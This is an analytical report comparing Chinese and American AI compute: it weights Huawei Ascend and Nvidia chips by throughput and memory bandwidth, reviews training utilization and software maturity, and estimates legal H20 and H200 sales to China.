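Epoch AI has also compared Huawei's and Nvidia's production by memory bandwidth, assuming that Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM. The 2026 supply of that HBM would be enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. These are equivalent to about 121,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput and about 300,000 in bandwidth. Nvidia's output is therefore nearly 200 times Huawei's by the first measure and 71 times by the second.

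The arithmetic and bandwidth ratios both start from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers. Nvidia's chips have 2.7 times as much arithmetic capacity per gigabyte of HBM, so the arithmetic ratio is 73 × 2.7, or 197. They have only 0.96 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte, so the bandwidth ratio is about 70. Huawei does well on bandwidth per gigabyte partly because Epoch AI assumes it will ship a version of the 950DT with 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB. Huawei lists both versions at 4 TB/s, so the smaller one has 50% more bandwidth per gigabyte. It also has less room for users' KV caches, a disadvantage that weighting chips by bandwidth doesn't account for.

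The ratio of 71 to 1 leaves out most of the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026, including the 910Cs built with stockpiled or smuggled HBM and all the 950PRs. Adding them, with the bandwidth weights in the table, brings Huawei's output to about 1.15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply about 20 million for Nvidia, a lead of roughly 18 to 1. Weighting the same chips by arithmetic performance instead gives roughly 25 to 1. Adding the omitted chips therefore changes the bandwidth ratio far more than switching from bandwidth to arithmetic changes the ratio for Huawei's full output.

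Epoch AI expects the two measures to diverge further. If Huawei still has only Chinese-made HBM in 2028, Epoch projects that Nvidia will lead by about 100 to 1 in arithmetic and 32 to 1 in bandwidth. Huawei would then ship 2.8 million H100-equivalents of bandwidth a year. Its chips would lag Nvidia's by the same three to four years on both measures, but memory bandwidth improves more slowly than arithmetic, so the same lag produces a smaller gap in bandwidth.

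### The Ascend 950DT against the B200

These weights can be checked against measurements from DeepSeek, which published charts of its inference software running on the 950DT and on Nvidia's B200. A December 2026 article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, compared the two chips using values read off the charts. The 950DT's specified memory bandwidth is half the B200's. The article lists the 950DT's FP8 throughput as 804 TFLOP/s, or 18% of the B200's. Epoch AI's figure of 1,000 TFLOP/s would make it 22%, and Huawei's different grades of chip may explain the discrepancy.

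DeepSeek used the same decode settings on both types of chip, spreading the model over 64 chips with about 130,000 tokens of context per request.

| Requests at once, per chip | 950DT (tokens per second) | B200 (tokens per second) | 950DT relative to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
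| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

Under the roofline model, the 950DT should do relatively worse as batches grow, and it does. But it should also never exceed 50% of the B200's speed, because it has half the bandwidth and less than half the arithmetic throughput. It reached 93% with eight requests, so the B200 was not using its full bandwidth. In batches this small, delays in scheduling and in communication between chips can take up much of the time, and faster memory does not shorten them. TMTPost's author credits the result to DeepSeek's software, which hides some of these delays and reduces how much data the chip has to move.

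The two chips are also closer in prefill than their specifications suggest. The 950DT processed about 30,000 to 32,000 tokens per second and the B200 about 80,000 to 88,000, so the 950DT consistently ran at about 37% of the B200's speed. That is about double the 18% predicted from peak arithmetic alone, so the B200 must have used a smaller share of its peak. The article suggests that DeepSeek chose settings that keep delays and communication low, even though they leave some of the B200's arithmetic capacity idle.

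The most useful row is the one closest to how DeepSeek runs the chip. In live service, the 950DT generates 137.9 tokens per second per output stream, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技). On DeepSeek's charts, each user gets about 130 tokens per second with 64 requests per chip and 210 with 32. TMTPost therefore infers that DeepSeek serves about 64 requests per chip, where the 950DT achieves 47% of the B200's speed. DeepSeek has not disclosed the number, and its live requests are shorter than those in the test. If the inference is right, the bandwidth ratio of 50% is a good guide to decode speed on these two chips, while the arithmetic ratio understates the 950DT's relative speed by more than half. These results come from one developer, which wrote the software for both chips, and they may not hold for other models.

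### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

A weight based on bandwidth alone leaves out how much a chip's memory can hold and how fast chips exchange data. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index on November 9 to account for arithmetic, memory and communication between chips together. The index models how chips would handle agentic work, in which an AI system carries out a long task in many steps and keeps returning to a growing record of what it has done. It holds the workload fixed and expresses each chip's capacity as a multiple of the capacity of a GB300, which is a B300 in a 72-chip rack.

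Nexithon Technologies reports that the index rates a GB300 at about 25 H100s, ten times the weight it would have by 8-bit throughput. Part of this advantage comes from the rack, since a GB300 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server on the same index. That B300 is still worth about 13 H100s (25 divided by 1.9), although it has only 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100.

Memory capacity may explain much of the rest. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, and one with eight B300s has 2,304 GB. If a model's parameters take up 400 GB, the H100 server has 240 GB left for KV caches and the B300 server has 1,904 GB, almost eight times as much. The B300 server can therefore keep many more long conversations in memory at once. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that the GB300 performed 20 times as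 well as Nvidia's Hopper chips on AA-AgentPerf, which measures how many agents a system can support.

The index could undo most of the gain that a bandwidth weight gives the H20. China's 1.5 million H20s equal about 88,000 GB300s by 8-bit throughput and about 748,000 by bandwidth. If an H20 is instead worth 1.19 H100s on agentic work, in line with its bandwidth, and a GB300 is worth 25, the H20s equal only about 71,000 GB300s, fewer than by 8-bit throughput. The 1.19 figure is rough, because the H20's larger memory could raise its value and its slow prefill could lower it. Even at twice that value, the H20s would equal about 143,000 GB300s, less than a fifth of the number by bandwidth. The H20's strength relative to the H100 is therefore a poor guide to how it compares with the newest American systems.

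Epoch AI has combined the index with its data on chip sales. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of 8-bit compute could support about 1.8 times as much agentic work on average as a year earlier. The benefit goes mainly to companies that can buy the newest systems, which US rules keep out of China. The American lead in agentic inference is therefore probably growing faster than the lead in H100e, though Chinese companies that rent Blackwells abroad also benefit.

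The index describes agentic work with long contexts, so using it to weight national totals would be misleading for training or short conversations. It also rates only chips, while agentic performance depends partly on the equipment around them. Nexithon Technologies cites a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius in which a server with eight B300s ran real coding sessions. Adding shared storage for KV caches raised its output 3.7-fold with the same chips. Without that storage, 60% of the server's prefill work was recomputing results it had already produced and discarded.

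### Which weight suits which work

The choice of weight should follow the property that limits the work in question.

| Work | Most suitable weight |
|---|---|
| Training, and prefill of new text | Peak throughput (H100e) |
| Decode in small or medium batches | Memory bandwidth |
| Agentic work with large models and long contexts | Measured or modeled output on that work |

Agentic work now makes up most of the demand for inference, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) in *AgentX*. They argue that older benchmarks, which typically had a model read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000, misrepresent this work because agents reuse most of their earlier text. Phoenix reports the same pattern in DeepSeek's live service, where the average input is 98,440 tokens and 97.2% of them are already stored, so only about 2,800 tokens per request need prefill. Reuse on this scale removes most of the arithmetic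 and makes memory and storage more important.

The server or rack that holds a chip can matter as much as the chip's specifications. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200 running DeepSeek's R1 model produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. The chip's arithmetic weight differs by about 10% between the two systems, and its bandwidth weight is the same in both.

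Bandwidth weights are also unreliable for chips with an unusual design. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq's LPU keeps data in memory on the chip itself and has no HBM. Its weight would be zero if only HBM bandwidth were counted. Counting its on-chip bandwidth of 150 TB/s would make one LPU equivalent to 45 H100s, but on-chip memory holds so little that a large model needs a great many of these chips.

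Finally, a chip's value depends on which other chips its owner has. Consider a hypothetical model with 40 billion parameters in FP8, which both an H20 and an H100 can hold. Each request has four tokens of new text to read for every token of output, and each chip decodes for 32 requests at once. The roofline model, again ignoring the KV cache, gives these upper limits:

| Arrangement | Output (tokens per second) |
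|---|---|
| One H100 | 1,870 |
| One H20 | 718 |
| Both, each handling its own requests | 2,587 |
| Both, with the H20 only decoding | 4,102 |

An H20 working alone is worth 0.38 of an H100. If it only decodes, while the H100 does all the prefill and the remaining decode, it adds as much output as 1.19 H100s. China's H20s are therefore worth more to a company that also has chips with faster arithmetic, such as H800s or Ascend 910Cs. To get the full benefit, the company has to send each request's KV cache from one type of chip to the other without delaying either.

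## Networking, software and the share of peak performance achieved

Weights based on throughput or bandwidth describe what a chip could do if its data always arrived on time. Developers train leading models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips lose much of their peak performance waiting for one another or for the software that directs them. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) measures the share of peak performance achieved. If MFU is lower on Chinese chips than on Nvidia's, H100e totals overstate China's compute.

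### How engineers divide a training job

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The chips run a batch of text through the model, work backward to find how each parameter should change, and then update the parameters. Large models do not fit on one chip, so engineers usually combine several ways of dividing the work:

- **Data parallelism:** groups of chips hold copies of the model and process different text. After each step they combine the changes they have calculated.
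- **Tensor parallelism:** several chips share each matrix multiplication. They exchange partial results many times per step, which requires very fast links.
- **Pipeline parallelism:** each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next chip.
- **Expert parallelism:** in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each token uses only a few of the many blocks of parameters, called experts, in a layer. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens travel between chips in every layer.

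Chips in a pipeline are idle for part of each training step even when the links are fast, because the last chips wait for work at the start and the first chips run out of it at the end. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei's paper on training a model with 135 billion parameters, gives the idle share as (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n), where p is the number of stages and n is the number of portions of text each pipeline processes per step. Huawei used eight stages and divided a batch of 2,048 sequences among 128 copies of the model, which gave each pipeline 16 portions. Its chips would therefore have been idle for 7/23, or 30%, of the time. The engineers reduced this to 6.8% by giving each chip six small groups of layers instead of one large one.

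The same formula helps explain why MFU falls as clusters grow. With twice as many chips and the same batch, each pipeline would get only eight portions, and the original schedule would leave its chips idle 47% of the time. Poor job placement lowers MFU further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that assigning a job to random servers in a 512-chip cluster can slow it by a factor of two to three through network congestion.

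### Calculating MFU

**MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)**

Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the token uses. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, adds further operations.

DeepSeek's V3, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters, provides an example. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, at about 250 billion operations per token:

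- 272.8 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds = 3.16 million tokens per second
- 3.16 million × 250 billion = 789,000 TFLOP/s for the cluster
- 789,000 ÷ 2,048 = 385 TFLOP/s per chip
- 385 ÷ 989 = 38.9% MFU

DeepSeek's share of peak performance depends on how the attention calculation is counted. A model that predicts text uses only earlier tokens, so about half of a full attention calculation is unnecessary. DeepSeek's share is 38.9% without that half and 43.7% with it. Attention can be a substantial part of the total arithmetic, and accounted for 15% to 27% of it in the small models that *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes.

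MFU also depends on which peak performance figure is the denominator. DeepSeek used the H800's 16-bit peak, although it ran most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8. Dividing by the FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s would give an MFU of only 19.5%. An analyst can compare two chips' MFU figures only if both use the same conventions.

MFU also excludes calculations that a chip repeats because it lacks the memory to store the results. A chip with little memory can therefore be constantly busy and still have a low MFU.

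### The H800's slower links

The H800 counts as 1.0 H100e because the weight does not account for its slower links. These links carry 200 GB/s in each direction, or 400 GB/s in total, and DeepSeek achieved about 160 GB/s in each direction in practice. Each chip also had a 50 GB/s network connection to other servers.

V3 was a demanding model for such links because DeepSeek spread its experts over 64 chips in eight servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that communication would have taken about as long as calculation. If the chips had done one after the other, they would have spent half their time waiting. DeepSeek avoided most of this loss in several ways:

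- It did not use tensor parallelism in training, because the reduced links made it inefficient.
- It wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, in which a chip calculates for one portion of text while the data for another portion is in transit. The schedule requires two copies of the parameters.
- It limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the slower network once per server, and the faster links inside the server then carry it to the right chips.
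- It assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks to moving data.

With these measures, pipeline idling took about 2 seconds of each 20-second step. The resulting MFU of 38.9% is high for an MoE model, so the slower links probably slowed V3's training only a little. But DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so nobody has measured the exact slowdown. The processing blocks set aside for communication make up 15% of the chip, and an H100 cluster would also have needed some of them for traffic between servers. A weight of 0.85 to 1.0 is therefore reasonable for an H800 training a model designed around its links. A model that relied on tensor parallelism would lose more performance.

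### Nvidia's racks and Huawei's SuperPoDs

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The table compares systems by the chips in their scale-up domain, the group of chips that share the fastest network. Most of the link speeds come from Epoch AI. The last two columns use each chip's H100e weights.

| System | Chips | Link per chip, one way (GB/s) | H100e in the domain | Link per H100e (GB/s) |
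|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 server | 8 | 200 | 8 | 200 |
| H100 server | 8 | 450 | 8 | 450 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 900 | 182 | 356 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 384 | 400 | 303 | 506 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1,000 | 4,100 | 1,980 |

CloudMatrix's chips have faster links relative to their arithmetic performance than the chips in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. The system also provides two-thirds more H100e than an NVL72, but it fills 16 racks instead of one.

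The Atlas figure is not comparable with the others because the system uses a different kind of network. NVL72 and CloudMatrix are non-blocking, meaning all their chips can send data at full speed at once, whichever chips they send it to. Huawei cannot build such a network for 8,192 chips. The Atlas, planned for the fourth quarter of 2026, has a hierarchical network, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Chips near each other have fast connections, while distant ones share links that can become congested.

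Each Atlas chip can send data into the network at 1,000 GB/s, but the rate between two distant chips may be much lower. Huawei has not published the system's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which data can cross between two halves of the system. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how well the Atlas would run a job spread over all its chips.

Nvidia's clusters also have a network hierarchy, with bandwidth per chip falling ninefold, to 100 GB/s, once data leaves an NVL72 rack. Matching an Atlas's 4,100 H100e would take about 23 racks joined by this slower network. The fair comparison is between those 23 racks and one Atlas, and the result depends on how much of a job's traffic stays within a rack.

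### When many weak chips add up

Large domains are most useful for serving MoE models. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer parameters to store and read, which partly makes up for its slower memory. It also increases traffic between chips, so the benefit depends on the network.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how bandwidth between chips limits V3's output speed. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time, and that communication is the only limit. With the 50 GB/s per chip of ordinary servers, a user could receive at most 67 tokens per second. With an NVL72's 900 GB/s, the limit would be about 1,200. The same calculation with CloudMatrix's 400 GB/s gives about 540, which is less than half of the NVL72's limit but eight times that of ordinary servers. These are theoretical maximums, and real systems are slower.

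Training is harder to spread over weaker chips because each one usually handles a smaller piece of the model, so the same job requires more exchanges of data between chips. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes training DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on CloudMatrix. Each of the 910C's two dies has only 64 GB of memory, so an ordinary way of dividing the model required four-way tensor parallelism. Communication took up 52% of the time that the chips spent running operations.

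CloudMatrix's fast network helped with expert traffic, but that made up only 14.5% of communication time. Tensor and data parallelism accounted for 48%, and pipeline parallelism for 37%, much of it spent waiting for other stages to finish. More bandwidth would not have removed those waits. The engineers instead divided the work more evenly and reduced tensor parallelism to two-way.

### Training results on Ascend and Nvidia chips

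The table collects published MFU figures. Besides the runs already described, it includes Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *Mecellem Models* (2026), which describes small models for Turkish legal text. Where a source gives two values, the first predates the engineers' optimizations.

| Model | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (135 billion parameters, not MoE) | 8,192 Ascend | 43%, then over 52% |
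| Pangu Ultra MoE (718 billion) | about 4,000, then 6,000 Ascend | 18.9%, then 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion, MoE), further training | Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix | 11.7%, then 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion, MoE) | 2,048 H800 | 38.9% |
| Beam | B300 | 21% |
| Mecellem (1.7 and 4 billion) | up to 400 H100 | 19–21% |

Huawei has no consistent disadvantage in these figures. Its best result is higher than any of the Nvidia results, and all three tuned Ascend runs had a higher MFU than Beam on B300s. But MFU is a share of each chip's own peak. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists the 910B's 16-bit peak as 295 TFLOP/s, so at 52% MFU it achieves 153 TFLOP/s, compared with 385 for DeepSeek's H800s.

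A slower chip is also easier to run near its peak. The 910B needs 184 operations per byte read from memory to reach its 16-bit peak, while the H100 needs 295. Pangu Ultra is also an easier model to run, because every token uses all its parameters and no data has to move between experts.

The two MoE models, V3 and Pangu Ultra MoE, are a better match because they use similar numbers of parameters per token, 37 billion and 39 billion. DeepSeek's cluster processed 1,542 tokens per second per H800. Huawei's cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 243 per chip. After adjusting for Pangu's slightly higher parameter count per token, each H800 did six times as much computation per second as each Huawei chip.

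Huawei's simulations for Pangu Ultra MoE modeled the 910B. If the 6,000 chips were 910Bs, higher peak 16-bit performance accounts for a factor of 3.4 in the H800's advantage per chip, and higher efficiency for the remaining factor of 1.8. That puts the Ascends' efficiency at only 56% of the H800's. The MFU figures, 30.0% for the Ascends and 38.9% for the H800, suggest 77%.

Part of the discrepancy probably comes from how the two companies counted operations. An MFU of 30% on a 910B implies about 364 billion operations per token, compared with DeepSeek's 250 billion. Longer training texts or counting more of the attention operations could explain the higher number. Some of the H800's lead in tokens comes from FP8, which the 910B does not support.

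MFU before optimization is a better guide to what an ordinary team could expect. The institute in Shenzhen started with open-source settings and reached an MFU of only 11.7%, about a third of its final figure. Huawei simulated about 10,000 model designs to find one that suited its chips, then raised MFU by 59% with a series of improvements. The largest gain came from reducing delays in the ordinary processors that send instructions to the AI chips.

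Nvidia's chips can also perform poorly without this effort. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for an MFU above 40% and looking for a fault if it is below 30%. Neither Beam nor Mecellem reached 30%. Comparing an untuned Ascend run with DeepSeek's highly tuned V3 would therefore exaggerate Huawei's disadvantage.

### CANN and CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and CANN is Huawei's equivalent. Both include kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. Developers have refined CUDA's kernels for many years. Epoch AI considers CANN, first released in 2018, far less mature.

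In the Shenzhen team's measurements, the 910C's matrix units were busy about 85% to 95% of the time during large matrix multiplications, so the hardware performed well on the most common work but less well on the rest. One training step launched more than 206,000 kernels, many of which only moved or converted data. The slowest kernel, which handled part of the training calculation for DeepSeek's new type of attention, took up 17% of the calculation time but kept the relevant arithmetic units busy for less than a tenth of that time.

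New model designs are particularly difficult for CANN because nobody has yet written efficient kernels for them. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes serving DeepSeek's V4-Flash and a version of it that handles images on 16 Ascend 910s. Getting both to work took 12 changes to the source code. For the image model, Yu also had to turn off two features that speed up communication, because they were incompatible with its inputs. The finished system gave correct results, but Yu did not run the same work on Nvidia chips, so the study does not show how much speed was lost.

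SemiAnalysis reports that one of Nvidia's own inference programs also ran V4 poorly at first and that it had to repair part of the program. AMD's software performed poorly in the first days too, but improved greatly within a month. A test run soon after a model's release can therefore greatly understate how well a chip will later run that model.

Epoch AI expects CANN to improve as Chinese developers use it more and report its faults. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, including improvements to communication, memory management and scheduling, according to Phoenix.

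### The claim that a 910C performs at 60% of an H100

Press reports in early 2025 attributed this figure to DeepSeek researchers. It was for inference, not training, and the reports did not specify the model, number format or batch size. Those details matter because the 910C has 96% of the H100's memory bandwidth but 79% of its 16-bit throughput, so under the roofline model its relative speed should change with the workload.

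The 0.60 figure is best read as a measured speed that already reflects the 910C's weaker hardware. Dividing it by the chip's bandwidth weight of 0.96 implies that software and other losses reduced performance to 63% of what the specifications suggest. Dividing by the arithmetic weight of 0.79 instead gives 76%.

The claim also predates CloudMatrix and most of the software work described above, and it does not cover the Ascend 950, which has a different balance of arithmetic and memory.

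### DeepSeek's experience with Ascend

DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

The MFU figures come only from teams that got their systems to work, so they leave out losses from failed runs. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on Ascend chips with 13.2 trillion tokens and saw no sudden jump in its error rate, so DeepSeek's failure does not show that the chips are incapable of long training runs. But Huawei knew the chips well and designed the model for them, while DeepSeek had to adapt its own methods to unfamiliar hardware.

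DeepSeek has had more success with inference. When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, Huawei said its whole line of Ascend systems could run the model, the South China Morning Post reported. DeepSeek warned that its service would have limited throughput until the second half of the year, when Huawei's 950 chips were due. The newspaper added that leading Chinese models still depended on advanced American chips for training.

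By December DeepSeek was using Ascend chips to run V4.1 Flash in production, TechNode reported. Phoenix gives DeepSeek's figures for live service on the 950DT. Half of all requests received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and at full load each chip processed 26,030 tokens of new input per second.

These figures allow a rough estimate of utilization in prefill. The earlier V4-Flash uses about 13 billion parameters per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026). If V4.1 Flash uses the same number, each token needs at least 26 billion operations, and the chip performs about 677 TFLOP/s of useful work. That is 68% of the 950DT's peak at FP8 or 34% of its peak at FP4. The model stores most of its parameters in FP4, but the right comparison depends on the format the chip calculates in.

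Even the lower figure is high compared with earlier results. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) cites DeepSeek's results on H800s, which processed up to 4,026 tokens of new input per second per chip with V3 and R1. The same calculation gives about 298 TFLOP/s, or 15% of the H800's FP8 peak. Newer software and a different model probably account for much of the improvement, so the comparison does not show that the 950DT is more efficient.

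DeepSeek's comparison of the 950DT with the B200 is more useful because it used the same model on both chips. The 950DT reached 47% of the B200's decode speed with half the bandwidth, so CANN no longer seems to slow the 950DT much, at least when a developer with DeepSeek's skills serves its own models.

### Failures and mixed clusters

Training usually stops when a chip or link fails, and the operator restarts it from a saved copy. The chance of a failure rises with the number of parts. Huawei's large systems need more chips, switches and optical links for a given amount of compute, so they should fail more often unless each part is more reliable. Yu's server had repeated faults under sustained load, and each one stopped the program and required a restart.

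Published MFU figures often leave out this lost time. Beam's MFU was 21% during steady training but 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. No comparable figures are available for Ascend and Nvidia clusters running the same job, so any allowance for Huawei's failure rate is a guess.

Clusters that mix different chips also lose performance when faster chips have to wait for slower ones. If an H100 splits a training batch equally with a 910B that runs at 0.3 of its speed, the pair does only 0.6 of the work the H100 would do alone. Dividing the batch in proportion to speed could bring the pair's output close to that of 1.3 H100s, but the software then has to handle chips with different memory and links. *ETH* (2026) tests software for this purpose on different versions of the 910B and, separately, on two types of Nvidia chip, but does not combine Huawei and Nvidia chips in one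 job.

A national total in H100e adds together chips from all suppliers. This is reasonable if each type of chip works on separate jobs, but a developer could not necessarily use all of them to train one model.

### A range for the utilization correction

An H100e total already reflects differences in peak throughput, so the correction should include only the difference in how much of that peak each side achieves:

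**Utilization correction = share of peak achieved on the domestic chip ÷ share achieved on the Nvidia chip**

The table applies this to the evidence above. For decode, it replaces peak throughput with peak memory bandwidth.

| Comparison | Work | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro on 910C, tuned, against V3 on H800 | Training | 0.88 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE against V3 on H800, by MFU | Training | 0.77 |
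| Pangu Ultra MoE against V3 on H800, by tokens per chip | Training | 0.56 |
| V4-Pro on 910C, untuned, against V3 on H800 | Training | 0.30 |
| 950DT against B200, 64 requests per chip | Decode | 0.94 |
| 910C against H100, using the 60% claim | Inference | 0.63 |

**For training, a correction of 0.5 to 0.9 is defensible.** The upper end applies to an expert team that has tuned its software for the chips, and the lower end reflects less preparation and the 910B's lack of FP8. The untuned result of 0.30 is too pessimistic for a national total because it compares a first attempt with one of the best results on Nvidia chips. A correction above 0.9 is possible if American developers get no more from their B300s than Beam did.

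**For inference, the correction to memory bandwidth ranges from about 0.6 to 1.0.** DeepSeek's results support the upper end for large developers that write their own software. The 950DT's stronger relative result in prefill is not enough evidence for a correction above 1.0, because DeepSeek's settings may have left part of the B200's capacity idle.

All these results come from Huawei's chips. Cambricon and the smaller designers may do worse, since fewer developers have worked on their software.

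Epoch AI's ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's in 2026 is roughly 25 to 1. Applying the training range would raise it to between 28 to 1 and 50 to 1, assuming that both companies' customers use all the chips for training. The adjustment is legitimate because Epoch AI's ratio uses peak specifications and leaves out software and networks.

Applying the correction to measured speeds would count the same handicap twice. For example, multiplying the 910C's weight of 0.79 by the claimed 60% gives 0.47 H100e, but the 60% already includes the chip's lower peak, so the measured value is 0.60. Deducting more for slow links or poor kernels would be the same mistake, because MFU already includes the time lost to both. Restarts need a separate deduction only if the MFU figure covers steady running alone and the estimate of fleet utilization counts a restarting chip as working.

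## Counting Nvidia chips in China, legal and smuggled

To count the chips Nvidia sells legally to China, analysts start from the revenue that Nvidia reports to investors. Smugglers don't report their sales, so analysts count smuggled chips using indictments, journalism and customs records, and then guess how much of the trade these sources miss.

### Legal sales

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many of each chip it sells. Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue:

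**Chips sold = revenue from AI computing hardware × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ its average price**

Epoch AI takes revenue from Nvidia's quarterly reports and China's share of it mostly from the company's comments to investors. China provided 19% of data-center sales while the A800 and H800 were legal, and about 13% in 2024. Prices come from press reports and analysts, so Epoch AI uses a range for each chip. In spring 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s at an estimated $10,000 to $13,000 each, which works out to 354,000 to 460,000 chips, or 53,000 to 69,000 H100e.

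ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data for its April 2026 tally of legal purchases and added a few AMD chips.

| Chip | Number bought | H100e | Share of chips | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 | 10% | 13% |
| A800 | 121,077 | 38,175 | 6% | 8% |
| H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 | 6% | 25% |
| H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 | 76% | 48% |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,105 | 2% | 5% |
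| Total | 1,966,141 | 462,724 | | |

H20s make up three-quarters of the chips but less than half of the H100-equivalent compute (H100e), although their share would be far larger if measured by memory bandwidth. H800s make up only 6% of the chips but provide a quarter of the H100e, without adjusting for their slower links.

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for the total. The H20 count is fairly reliable. Analysts cited by Reuters put 2024 shipments at about a million, and adding roughly 400,000 for spring 2025 gives about 1.4 million, close to ChinaTalk's 1.5 million. The A100 count is the least reliable because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, so analysts have to estimate China's share. It may also be too low, since Epoch AI's Nvidia model starts in 2022 and the A100 went on sale in 2020.

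The weight for AMD's MI308X looks too high. ChinaTalk's figures imply 0.66 H100e per chip, which would give the chip a TPP of about 10,500. AMD could not have sold a chip that powerful to China without a license, because the limit was 4,800. At that limit, the weight would be 0.30, and the legal total would fall by about 12,000 H100e.

Nvidia has disclosed some sales figures that can be used to test the method. Epoch AI's model estimates that Nvidia sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s through October 2025, compared with the 4 million Nvidia disclosed, and 2.5 million Blackwells, compared with 3 million. The disclosures exclude China, so they can't be used to check the Chinese counts directly.

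### H200 sales since December 2025

ChinaTalk left out the H200 because orders for it were still unconfirmed in April 2026. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, according to the Institute for Progress. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock and made about 250,000 more by early March, then paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports.

In mid-July, US Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler said that H200 deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that ByteDance and Tencent received some of the first chips, but that most licensed H200s had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them.

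Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Few of the chips have reached the mainland. About 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had entered the mainland. That fits Reuters' report that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

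The possible H200 counts therefore differ enormously:

| What the analyst counts | H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders by January 2026 | more than 2,000,000 |
| Maximum under the US export cap | 787,000–1,000,000 |
| Chips in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Sales in the quarter to October 25, at a reported $27,000 each | about 89,000 |
| Chips that entered the mainland by November 2026 | about 40,000 |

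The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $16.2 billion, nearly seven times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia's Hopper sales to China in the previous quarter were also very small. Either Nvidia has not yet recorded most of these chips as sold, or the count is wrong.

The last row is the right one to use for effective compute, because chips in a warehouse aren't being used. That row raises the legal total by 9%, to about 503,000 H100e. If Beijing let in the Hong Kong stockpile, the total would more than double.

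### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips entered China in violation of US export controls through the end of 2025. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI makes two separate estimates of the total, one from evidence of each step.

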